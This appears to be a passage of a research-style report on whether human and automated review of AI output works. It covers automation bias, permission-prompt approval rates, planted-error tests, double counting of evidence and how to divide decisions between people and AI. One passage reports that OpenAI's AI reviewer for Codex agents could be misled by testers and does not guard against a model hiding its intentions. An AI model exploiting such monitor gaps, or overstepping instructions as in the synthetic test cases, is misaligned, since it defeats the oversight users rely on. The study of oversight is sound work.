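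### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues describe *automation bias* as the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

A biased engineer and one who copies the AI for good reasons may approve exactly the same changes for months, but they behave differently when conditions change. The one with good reasons checks more carefully when the reported probability rises from 1% to 30% or when a mistake would be more serious, and speaks up after hearing about Friday's switch-off. The biased engineer keeps approving, or looks only for reasons to approve.

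People may check AI output less by choice or without noticing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some said they checked less when little was at stake, which can be sensible. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it".

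Repeating an AI's mistake doesn't prove that a reviewer is biased. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. But anyone who relies on a good source will sometimes repeat its mistakes. If a doctor who is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is right, starts copying an AI that is right 90% of the time, the doctor's accuracy falls to zero on the cases the AI gets wrong but rises to 90% overall. To show bias, a study has to include all the cases, or show that the person had contrary evidence and ignored it.

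### Why the approval rate proves nothing

If 2% of changes are defective, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all changes, and so does a reviewer who rejects 2% at random. Out of 10,000 changes, both reject 200. All 200 changes the perfect reviewer rejects are defective, compared with about 4 of the 200 the random reviewer rejects. A reviewer who approves everything without looking has an approval rate of 100%, which is hardly different from 98%.

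The best-known approval rates come from coding agents that ask permission before running a command. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026 it reported 97%, and said that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. That may well be true, but we can't tell from the 97% rate, because most commands are harmless. The comparison with plans is only slightly better evidence, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one.

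OpenAI's experience shows that a high approval rate proves little. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains why the company built an alternative to permission prompts for its coding agent, Codex. Users who tired of the prompts could give Codex full access, and a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had written rules that allowed any command starting with "python". In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a mode in which a separate AI agent decides whether to approve an action, instead of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where Codex can act without approval. The AI reviewer approved all but 7 of the other 720. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those 7, so only 3 of the 10,000 actions interrupted a person.

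This reviewer approves 99% of what it reviews, a higher rate than that of the Claude Code users. Yet it blocked 90.3% of synthetic test cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it, and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, reports that people clicked through familiar prompts out of habit, fatigue or time pressure. Software that learns from past approvals which prompts to skip could therefore count these approvals as signs of trust. A user who stops approving individual steps may still be paying attention. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users more often let the agent work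 without step-by-step approval but also interrupt it more often.

### Planting errors

A more direct test is to insert a known error and see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

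The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6% (95% interval about 12% to 16%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

A detection rate has to be compared with the false-alarm rate, because someone who blocks 13.6% of commands at random would also catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Suppose the testers rejected 3% of harmless commands, which is about how often ordinary users reject prompts. A rejection would then have a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, which is quite informative, but an approval would have a likelihood ratio of 0.89 and would lower a 10% risk only to 9%.

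Anthropic also ran its automated check, auto mode, on the same commands. It blocked 937 and missed 116. The testers caught 6 of those 116, or about 5%, which is well below their overall rate, so auto mode would have caught nearly everything they did. Anthropic was studying its own product. The testers also had none of their own projects at risk, and people protecting their own files might do better.

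The share of planted errors that reviewers catch depends strongly on which errors are planted, so a company that plants only obvious ones will overestimate its reviewers. In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect but still passed the visible checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), but the rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects they faced, and beginners fixed 17%.

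The participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had missed the defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Small tests give imprecise estimates. If an engineer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. If the engineer catches none, the rate is probably below 14%, which is enough to conclude that the review isn't working for errors of that kind.

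Reviewers may also catch planted errors more often than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on AI-written database queries. The checks stopped at least 70% of every kind of planted error, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. This report has no such comparison for human reviewers, but a person who invents errors will probably think of the noticeable ones first, so past defects that got through review are better test material.

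An engineer can miss an error even when looking for one. To check whether that happened, the company can hand the change back, say that it contains an error, and ask the engineer to find it. An engineer who finds it in two minutes could have found it the first time, but one who still can't find it needs training or better information about what the AI is doing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and links 31 of them to approval prompts that lacked information people needed. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) adds that a reviewer also needs enough control over the system to intervene, and enough time to intervene before a small problem becomes serious. Reading more carefully won't help an engineer who sees the change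 only after it has gone live.

### The costs and ethics of planting errors

Whoever plants an error must first make sure it can't hurt anyone. Anthropic changed only the words on the screen. A company that plants errors in real code should have software that blocks those changes whatever the reviewer decides. Hospitals should use past cases with known outcomes and keep the test separate from current patients' treatment.

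Reviewers should know that errors are occasionally planted, even if they don't know when. Secret tests could make them suspect that the company is trying to catch them out, and a manager who disciplines someone over a single miss will confirm that. Even with 20 planted errors per engineer, the results are better suited to finding faults in the process than to ranking staff.

The tests also use up reviewers' attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats this attention as a limited resource and argues that sending people more actions to approve can make the outcome less safe, because each routine request leaves less attention for the dangerous ones. Planting an error in one of every 200 changes adds little work, but an engineer would have to review 4,000 changes to see 20 planted errors.

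Planting errors more often would save time but distort the test. If 2% of changes are naturally defective and the company plants errors in another 2%, the defect rate doubles, and engineers have good reason to be more suspicious than usual. The AI's reported defect probabilities also become too low, because the AI made them before anyone inserted the errors. The company should keep planted cases out of the data it uses to check calibration or train the AI.

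### Second looks, withheld reports and reading time

A company can also have someone re-review a sample of approved changes without seeing the report or the first verdict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing agreements this way. If 2% of changes are defective and the first engineer approved at random, about 2% of the approved changes will be defective too. Ruling out random approval at 95% confidence takes about 150 re-reviewed approvals with no defects. In the confidence band where the AI reports a 10% chance of a defect, about 30 are enough, so it makes sense to begin with the riskier bands.

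If possible, the second look should include extra testing, because a colleague with the same habits will miss the same defects. A separate check is to give the change back to the same engineer without the report. If they flag it this time, they probably had evidence that they left out of their approval.

But the engineer may remember the case. In a study described below, some radiologists read each X-ray both with and without the AI's prediction, at least two weeks apart. Their estimates moved towards the prediction when they could see it, but not when they had only seen it in an earlier session. Two weeks therefore seems long enough to keep an earlier prediction from influencing the reviewer, at least for X-rays.

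Withholding the report at random on a small share of cases gives similar information during normal work. Altering the report is riskier, and the results are harder to interpret. If the company shows 30% instead of 10%, a good engineer should become more willing to block the change, because the report is evidence, so a changed verdict isn't a sign of rubber-stamping. A rubber-stamper's verdict follows the number but doesn't change when the code gets worse and the report stays the same. Planted errors already test for this without a false number. If a company alters reports, it should use old cases, because engineers who learn that some of the numbers are fake will have reason to trust all of them less.

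Reading time is the easiest measure to collect. An engineer who approves a 600-line change in 20 seconds hasn't read it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference may be the time it took to repair the defect, so a company should measure only the time before the reviewer's verdict.

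A check for rubber-stamping also shouldn't treat activity as evidence of attention. Participants who resolved the defect spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading, compared with 43% for those who missed it. A short reading time shows only that the engineer didn't look, which may have been the right decision if the AI reported a 0.1% chance of a problem.

### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

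People can also put in effort and still do no better than the AI. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after talking to a language model. Half of them also saw AI-written arguments for both answers. The model alone got 75% of the questions right. People who didn't see the arguments got 69%, and those who did got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

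The main experiment allowed much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they estimated which answer was right, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The half who also received research suggestions from the model got 73% right, and the others got 74%. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done at least as well on average by copying them.

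After the research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong, so the research was of some use. But several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and concluded that it must be right.

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but it can be very weak evidence. If 75 of an AI's 100 answers are right and research exposes 5 of the 25 wrong ones, confidence in the remaining 95 should rise from 75% to 79%. Average confidence in the 25 wrong answers should fall to about 63%, because it drops to zero for the 5 exposed. If it rises instead, people are reading too much into unsuccessful searches, unless they began with less confidence than the AI's record justified. Experts judged that only 39% of the model's research suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer,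 so an unsuccessful search often meant little.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging 2022 study, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

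A reviewer who answers the questions they know and copies the AI's answers to the rest can outscore the AI without checking its reasoning. Suppose the AI gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the reviewer knows the answers to 20, of which the AI would get 12 right. The reviewer gets those 20 right, plus 48 of the 80 copied answers, for a total of 68. The advantage disappears once a better model also gets those 20 right. Such reviewers add private evidence, but only on subjects they already know, so the company shouldn't expect them to catch errors elsewhere.

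### Counting the same evidence twice

Combining the judgment of the radiologists mentioned above with a good AI gave disappointing results, even though the radiologists had useful information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate how likely it was that patients had certain chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists.

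The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they could use information the AI didn't have. Seeing the AI's predictions didn't significantly improve the radiologists' assessments on average, although the radiologists moved towards those predictions. The predictions improved their assessments when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and made them worse when the AI was unsure.

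To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' estimates:

log of final odds = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × log of the radiologist's own odds

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b = d = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists' weights were about b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI too little weight. Alone, this mistake would waste some of the AI's value but never make a decision worse, because the estimate would still move in the right direction. The harm came from a second mistake. In the version of the formula that fitted best, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

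For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and estimates a 50% chance. The AI reads the same shadow more accurately and reports 30%. If the radiologist has no other information, the right answer is 30%. But 30% is higher than the base rate of 10%, so it looks like evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of 3.9. A radiologist who treats it as a separate piece of evidence will go up from 50% to 79%, or to 59% if they give it the low weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated. In the experiment, too, seeing an AI prediction between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, whereas correct use would have lowered them.

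In code review, counting the same evidence twice can look like rubber-stamping. Suppose 30% of changes to an old billing module are defective, and a change comes with a set of tests of a kind half as common among defective changes as among sound ones. The AI takes the tests into account and reports an 18% chance that the change is defective, just above the threshold for blocking it. The engineer reads the same tests and also arrives at 18%. If the engineer then treats the AI's report as independent evidence, the estimate falls to 10% and the engineer approves the change. The engineer's reading time would look normal, and telling the engineer to be more careful would not help.

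Amin and colleagues work out when this kind of double counting makes assistance harmful. Their model measures overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the overlap is below one half, seeing the AI's estimate always improves the person's decisions. If it is above one half, a weak AI makes those decisions worse, because the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of the little new information it provides.

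A more precise AI can still help the person, but with slightly more precision it may do better alone. Here, a source's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, and the person's evidence and the prior each have a precision of 1. With an overlap of two thirds, an AI with a precision below 0.67 makes the person's decisions worse. Between 0.67 and 1.11, the person with the AI does best. Above 1.11, the AI alone does best, so involving the person makes decisions worse once the AI is more than 11% more precise than they are. If the overlap is above three quarters, the person with the AI is never the best option. These limits assume that people give the AI its full weight, which the radiologists didn't, so the exact numbers won't carry over. In the same model, a person who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse than the AI alone.

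A company can check its records for double counting if engineers state a probability both before and after they see the report. Suppose 4% of all changes are defective, and take the changes that the engineer, before seeing the report, and the AI both put at 10%. An engineer who treats the two estimates as independent will end up at about 23%. That is right if about 23% of these changes turn out to be defective, but if only 10% do, the engineer has counted the same evidence twice.

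## Deciding which cases to review and whose verdict stands

Even an engineer who never counts evidence twice will often be unable to change the decision, because the evidence isn't strong enough for the case at hand. How strong it has to be depends on the report and the decision threshold. Write r for the report, t for the threshold and L for the verdict's likelihood ratio within the confidence band. The odds of a defect are r/(1 − r) before the verdict and L times that afterwards. The company should block a change when the odds are above t/(1 − t), so a flag turns a release into a block only if

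L > [t/(1 − t)] / [r/(1 − r)]

If the report is above the threshold, the company would block the change even without a review. A reviewer's approval reverses that decision only if the approval's L is below the same number.

In the billing example, t is 1/6, which is odds of 1 to 5. To stop a change, a flag needs a likelihood ratio above 1.8 when the reported risk is 10%, and one of nearly 20 when it is 1%. Reviewer A's flags have a likelihood ratio of 6, so they can stop a change with a reported risk of 10%, by raising the risk to 40%, but not one with a reported risk of 1%.

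A approves 40% of defective changes and 90% of sound ones, so A's approvals have a likelihood ratio of about 0.44. Putting both ratios into the formula shows that A can change the decision only for reports between about 3% and 31%. Below that range the company should release the change whatever A thinks, and above it the company should block it. (This assumes that A is equally good in every confidence band, which the company would have to check.)

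The range depends on the threshold. If the two kinds of error do equal harm, t is 1/2 and the range runs from 14% to 69%. A's flag on a change with a report of 10% then makes no difference, because it raises the probability of a defect only to 40%, which is below 50%. If a missed defect does 100 times as much harm as a needless block, the range runs from about 0.2% to 2%. A should then review a change with a report of 1%, but not one with a report of 10%, which the company should block in any case. So a rule that "low-risk" changes need no review makes sense only for a particular threshold.

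### What a review has to save

A verdict that can change the decision may still not be worth the reviewer's time. For a report below the threshold, review pays if

r × s × M − (1 − r) × f × F > c

where s is the share of defective changes that the reviewer flags, f is the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags, M is the harm from a missed defect, F is the harm from blocking a sound change, and c is the cost of the review. The first term is what the flags save and the second is what the false alarms cost. Above the threshold, review pays by releasing sound changes, so the condition becomes (1 − r) × (1 − f) × F − r × (1 − s) × M > c.

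With M = 10 and F = 2, this gives the 0.42 units that A's verdict was worth at a report of 10%. At 4% the verdict can still change the decision, but it is worth only 0.05 units. If a review must save at least 0.3 units to be worth doing, A should review only changes with reports between about 8% and 26%. The verdict saves the most at the threshold, 0.83 units, so if a review must save more than that, A shouldn't review anything for this purpose.

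### Five ways to divide the decision

The 1,000 changes from the calibration check show how much the division of work matters. After the company has corrected the one wrong band, 700 changes have a report of 1%, 200 have 5%, 80 have 20% and 20 have 40%. Each review by A costs 0.3 units.

| Arrangement | Loss from wrong decisions | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's report decides alone | 322 | 0 | 322 |
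| A reviews everything, and the company blocks whatever A flags | 356 | 300 | 656 |
| A reviews everything, and a statistical rule combines verdict and report | 249 | 300 | 549 |
| A reviews only the changes with a report of 20% | 271 | 24 | 295 |

*Letting the AI decide alone* costs nothing per case and is the right choice wherever the report lies outside the reviewer's range. But it discards all private evidence, and unless the company keeps testing a random sample, nobody checks whether the reports are still calibrated.

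*Letting the human decide with the report in view* is the usual arrangement and the most flexible, because the engineer can act on kinds of evidence nobody anticipated. Someone who used the report perfectly would match the statistical rule in the table and would never do worse on average than the AI alone. The second row shows the opposite extreme, in which A ignores the report. A's flags are informative, yet following all of them is worse than having no reviewer, even if A works for free. Most of the damage comes from the 700 safest changes, where A blocks about 69 sound changes to catch 4 defects.

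*Routing by confidence* sends a case to a person only when the report is near the threshold. It gives the best total here, and Google DeepMind researchers also found that it beat the AI alone and people alone at checking AI-written sentences. But nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes, so an engineer who knows about Friday's switch-off can't stop a change that never reaches them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) raises the same problem. Its most accurate option was a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise kept the person's answer. The researchers calculated that result from answers people had given under another arrangement, so it's only a benchmark.

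*Letting the human override the AI only when certain* suits that engineer. A call to the payments provider can establish that the interface will be gone on Friday, and then the AI's report no longer matters. The company doesn't need statistics on the engineer's past verdicts. But this rule ignores weaker evidence, including most of A's flags, which are worth following in the right band even though they are wrong 60% of the time.

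*A statistical rule* makes the best use of whatever the company has recorded, and has the table's lowest loss from wrong decisions. But it needs blind verdicts and outcomes for enough cases, and new ones when the model changes. It also can't use what the engineer didn't record, so if the engineer only flags a case, the rule treats "I have a bad feeling" the same as "the interface is being switched off".

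The company can mix these arrangements. It could use the AI's confidence to decide which changes go to a reviewer, statistically combine the reviewer's verdict with the AI's report on those changes, and let any engineer stop any change for a reason that someone can verify.

Routing works only if the company sets the limits from evidence. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a system in which one AI answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. If the score is high enough, the answer goes out. Otherwise the first AI revises it and tries again. Lowering the score limit or allowing more attempts releases more answers, but can raise or lower the share that are wrong. Cho and Sun therefore have experts judge answers that the candidate rules would have released. They approve only rules whose error rate is shown to be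 below a tolerance, here 5%, and choose the approved rule that releases the most answers.

For a single rule, 59 released answers without an error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 5%. A company that tests ten rules at once might need 104, because there is a greater chance that a bad rule passes by luck. In the financial test, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24% as expert judgments accumulated, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released answers after consistently high scores, either exceeded the 5% error tolerance or released at most 1.3% of answers.

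### Why no fixed formula for combining probabilities is safe

A company without such records might choose a formula in advance, such as averaging the AI's probability with the engineer's or following whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that such a formula can always go wrong. They consider any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a yes or a no. They measure accuracy, so both kinds of error matter equally and the threshold is 50%.

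They call a rule *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the situation. That seems easy to achieve. Yet they prove that a reliable rule must always give the same party's answer, except when another party states exactly 0% or 100%. (If the favoured party says exactly 50%, the rule can choose either answer, but it has to choose the same one every time.)

The proof constructs a situation in which the rule fails. Take the rule that averages the two probabilities and calls a change defective if the average is above 50%. First, find a case where the rule contradicts one of the parties. If the AI says 40% and the engineer says 80%, the average is 60%, which contradicts the AI. Then invent a batch of changes in which the AI was right:

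| Changes | Defective | AI says | Engineer says | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 12 | 12 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Both parties are calibrated. The AI can't tell the first two groups apart, and 2 of those 5 changes are defective. The engineer can't tell the first group from the third, and 12 of those 15 are defective. The averaging rule and the engineer both classify all 17 changes as defective, which is right for 14 of them. The AI gets 15 right because it is wrong only about the second group.

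Swapping the AI and the engineer produces a second batch, in which the rule gets 14 changes right, the AI 14 and the engineer 15. Across both batches, the AI and the engineer are still calibrated and each gets 29 of 34 changes right, but the rule gets only 28.

The same construction works for any rule that doesn't always follow the same party. Such a rule must contradict each party in some case, so for each party there is a batch on which the rule does worse than that party and no better than the others. On a mix of these batches, the rule does worse than every party.

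Certainty is an exception because a calibrated 100% can't be wrong, whatever anyone else knows. But if a calibrated engineer gives 1,000 changes a 95% chance of being defective, about 50 of them are sound, and those 50 could be exactly the ones the AI puts at 10%. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes. They compare this with sports in which software makes the line or offside calls it is certain about.

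The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that calibration can't guarantee that averaging will do well, not that averaging would do badly at a typical company. It also assumes that performance is measured by counting right answers. If the company instead scores the combined probability by its squared error, averaging never does worse than the less accurate of the two parties.

### What the theorem leaves open

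The theorem doesn't apply if the company knows something about how the two parties' judgments are related. For example, if their evidence is independent given the outcome, the company can multiply their likelihood ratios. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but flags from both raise it to 83.1%, which could easily justify treatment when a single flag could not. The company can't assume this independence when an AI and an engineer read the same code.

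The other possibility is that the company has data on how often each combination of report, verdict and outcome occurs, like the table for reviewer A. In the batch of 17 changes, a company with such data would notice that the change is sound whenever the AI says 40% and the engineer says 80%, and it would get all 17 right. The AI and the engineer together had enough information to classify every change correctly, and the averaging rule failed only because it was chosen without looking at their joint record.

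Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examine a case in between. A person knows how good their own forecasts are and how often the AI's forecasts differ from them, but has only a rough idea of how good the AI's are. In review the roles are usually reversed, since the company knows the AI's record and is unsure about the reviewer's, but the mathematics is the same. If the company knew the full joint record, any new information would help. Without it, the company can guarantee an improvement only if the errors of the two don't go together, or if

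γ < δ × n

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the newcomer's forecasts and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the existing forecasts that is noise. A more accurate AI has a smaller n, so a reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes is less likely to add anything. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) likewise proves that, in its model, no way of combining the two parties' answers beats the better party once the correlation between their errors exceeds a critical value.

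Shared errors seem to be common. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 models and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Asking the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. The experiment results were the only case, among 12 combinations of prompt and task, in which a positive correlation became negative. A company therefore can't count on a prompt to stop an AI from sharing its reviewers' mistakes, and is better off collecting outcomes.

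### Using verdicts where algorithms see no difference

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn such data into a method for deciding where to use a person's verdict. It has three steps:

1. Choose a class of algorithms that would be feasible for the task.
2. Sort the cases into groups within which no algorithm in the class is much use. Formally, the covariance between any such algorithm's prediction and the outcome is at most a small number α in every group.
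3. Within each group, fit a simple rule that predicts the outcome from the person's verdict.

If the class of algorithms contains only the company's current AI, the groups are that AI's confidence bands. A larger class supports a stronger conclusion, because a reviewer's verdict that still helps within the groups contains information that no algorithm in the class can extract from the data.

They prove that within each group, the fitted rule's average squared error is at least 4C² − 2α lower than that of any algorithm in the class, where C is the covariance between verdict and outcome. For reviewer A in the 10% band, C is 0.06 − 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.045, so the guaranteed improvement is about 0.008 if α is negligible. The error actually falls by 0.016, from 0.090 to 0.074. For reviewer B, C is zero and the fitted rule ignores the verdict, so the company doesn't have to decide in advance whom to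 trust.

They tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition. Three radiologists were about as accurate overall as the algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. But 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, were called positive by all eight algorithms. Of the patients in this group who didn't have a collapsed lung, the radiologists correctly identified between 19% and 48%, and the algorithms identified none.

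Whether that should change any decisions is less clear. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 didn't. The first radiologist called 35 of the 148 negative, rightly for 18 and wrongly for 17, so following that radiologist instead of the algorithms would get one more patient right. Following the third would also get one more right, and following the second would get nine fewer right. If missing a collapsed lung is even slightly worse than a false alarm, none of the three verdicts is strong enough on its own to overturn the algorithms. The study took the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the right answer, so habits that radiologists share may have made the verdicts look more informative than they were.

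In the emergency-room study, Alur and colleagues used the method to divide decisions between physicians and an algorithm. For each of the seven groups of patients, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician, which makes 2,187 possible policies. One policy left only one group to the physicians and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who didn't need hospital care, compared with 77% for the physicians. But it admitted only 97.4% of those who did need it, compared with 99.7% for the physicians.

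About 42% of patients needed care, so for every 1,000 patients this policy would avoid roughly 136 unnecessary admissions and miss 10 more patients who needed care. It is better only if missing a patient is less than 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Clinical guidelines require algorithms to catch at least 99% of patients who need care, which rules this policy out. A more cautious policy automatically admitted the 7.6% of patients at highest risk and left the rest to the physicians. The physicians had admitted all of those high-risk patients anyway, so this policy would save some of their time without changing any decision. A hospital would need to test its chosen policy on new patients, since the policy that performed best out of 2,187 on a test set of 724 patients may have done so by chance.

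### Five arrangements in one experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compares these arrangements most directly. Its August 2026 version reports a large fact-checking experiment in which participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could look things up online. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and a chance of winning $20 that grew with the accuracy of their stated probabilities. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities.

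The analysis depends on V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing that the AI puts the chance of truth at x. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. So if human review costs nothing, the system should leave a statement to people when V(x) exceeds the AI's accuracy and let the AI classify it when V(x) is lower. Once the researchers have estimated V, they can predict the accuracy of policies they haven't tried.

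This assumes that people's accuracy depends on the AI only through the number x that they see. The assumption holds, for example, if people combine the AI's number sensibly with independent evidence of their own. It also allows for some biases, and for people making less effort when the number is near 0% or 100%. It can fail if the human and the AI share evidence. Suppose a display shows 50% for a set of statements, but the AI's actual probability is 100% for half of them and 0% for the rest. People with the same evidence as the AI would judge all of these correctly, but they would do no better than chance on statements to which the AI actually assigns 50%.

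In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's number. They were right 73.5% of the time and the AI was right 73.3% of the time, but not always on the same statements. When the AI's number was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it.

These limits roughly fit the rule for when a verdict can change a decision. Someone who is right 62% of the time, whether a statement is true or false, gives verdicts with a likelihood ratio of 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6. If both kinds of error are equally bad, such verdicts can change the decision only when the AI reports a probability between 38% and 62%.

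V was also approximately convex (its graph curves upwards). People were therefore at least as accurate, on average, when they saw the AI's exact number as when they saw a less precise version. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and show people its number on the rest.

In the second stage, two months later, new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The "traffic light" policy could show only 24%, 57% or 81%.

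| Policy | Accuracy predicted from stage 1 | Accuracy in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, people decide the rest with the AI's number | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything with a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything with the AI's number | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without it | 67.3% | 68.9% |

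All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points. The largest miss was for people working without the AI's number, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people, which slightly violates the assumption.

People who saw the AI's number and had the final say were less accurate than the AI alone. Routing statements by confidence was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so people did contribute something. But showing them the AI's number on the statements they were sent raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing which statements to send to people, rather than from having people and AI work on the same statement.

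### Why people did worse than the AI they could see

The participants could have copied the AI whenever it was confident. When they didn't, they might have trusted the AI too little or themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues measured these two errors separately by comparing the participants' final probabilities with those that correct weighting of both sources would have produced. Removing the participants' overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have raised it by only 0.1.

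The raw answers support the same conclusion. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. However, the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and it assumes that all participants combine evidence by the same rule.

The radiologists in the earlier experiment had the opposite problem. They gave the AI too little weight and their own reading about the right weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may have a better idea of their own ability but distrust outside advice. If so, a company should find out which mistake its reviewers make before training them, because telling overconfident reviewers how good the AI is won't correct their overconfidence.

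The company could also ask people for a probability and have software combine it with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best such combination would be right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for routing, so collecting human probabilities on every statement would gain almost nothing. Where the AI was confident, the human probability hardly ever justified a different answer, and where it was unsure, people's own answers were already about as good as the combination. But the participants had seen the AI's number before they gave these probabilities, and they made less effort when the AI was confident, so judgments made without seeing it might have been somewhat more useful.

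### What happens when the AI improves

To see what a newer model would change, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol on 5,000 of the statements. They kept their estimate of V and didn't run a new experiment with people.

| AI | AI alone | People decide everything with its number | Best division | Share left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web search | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
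| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

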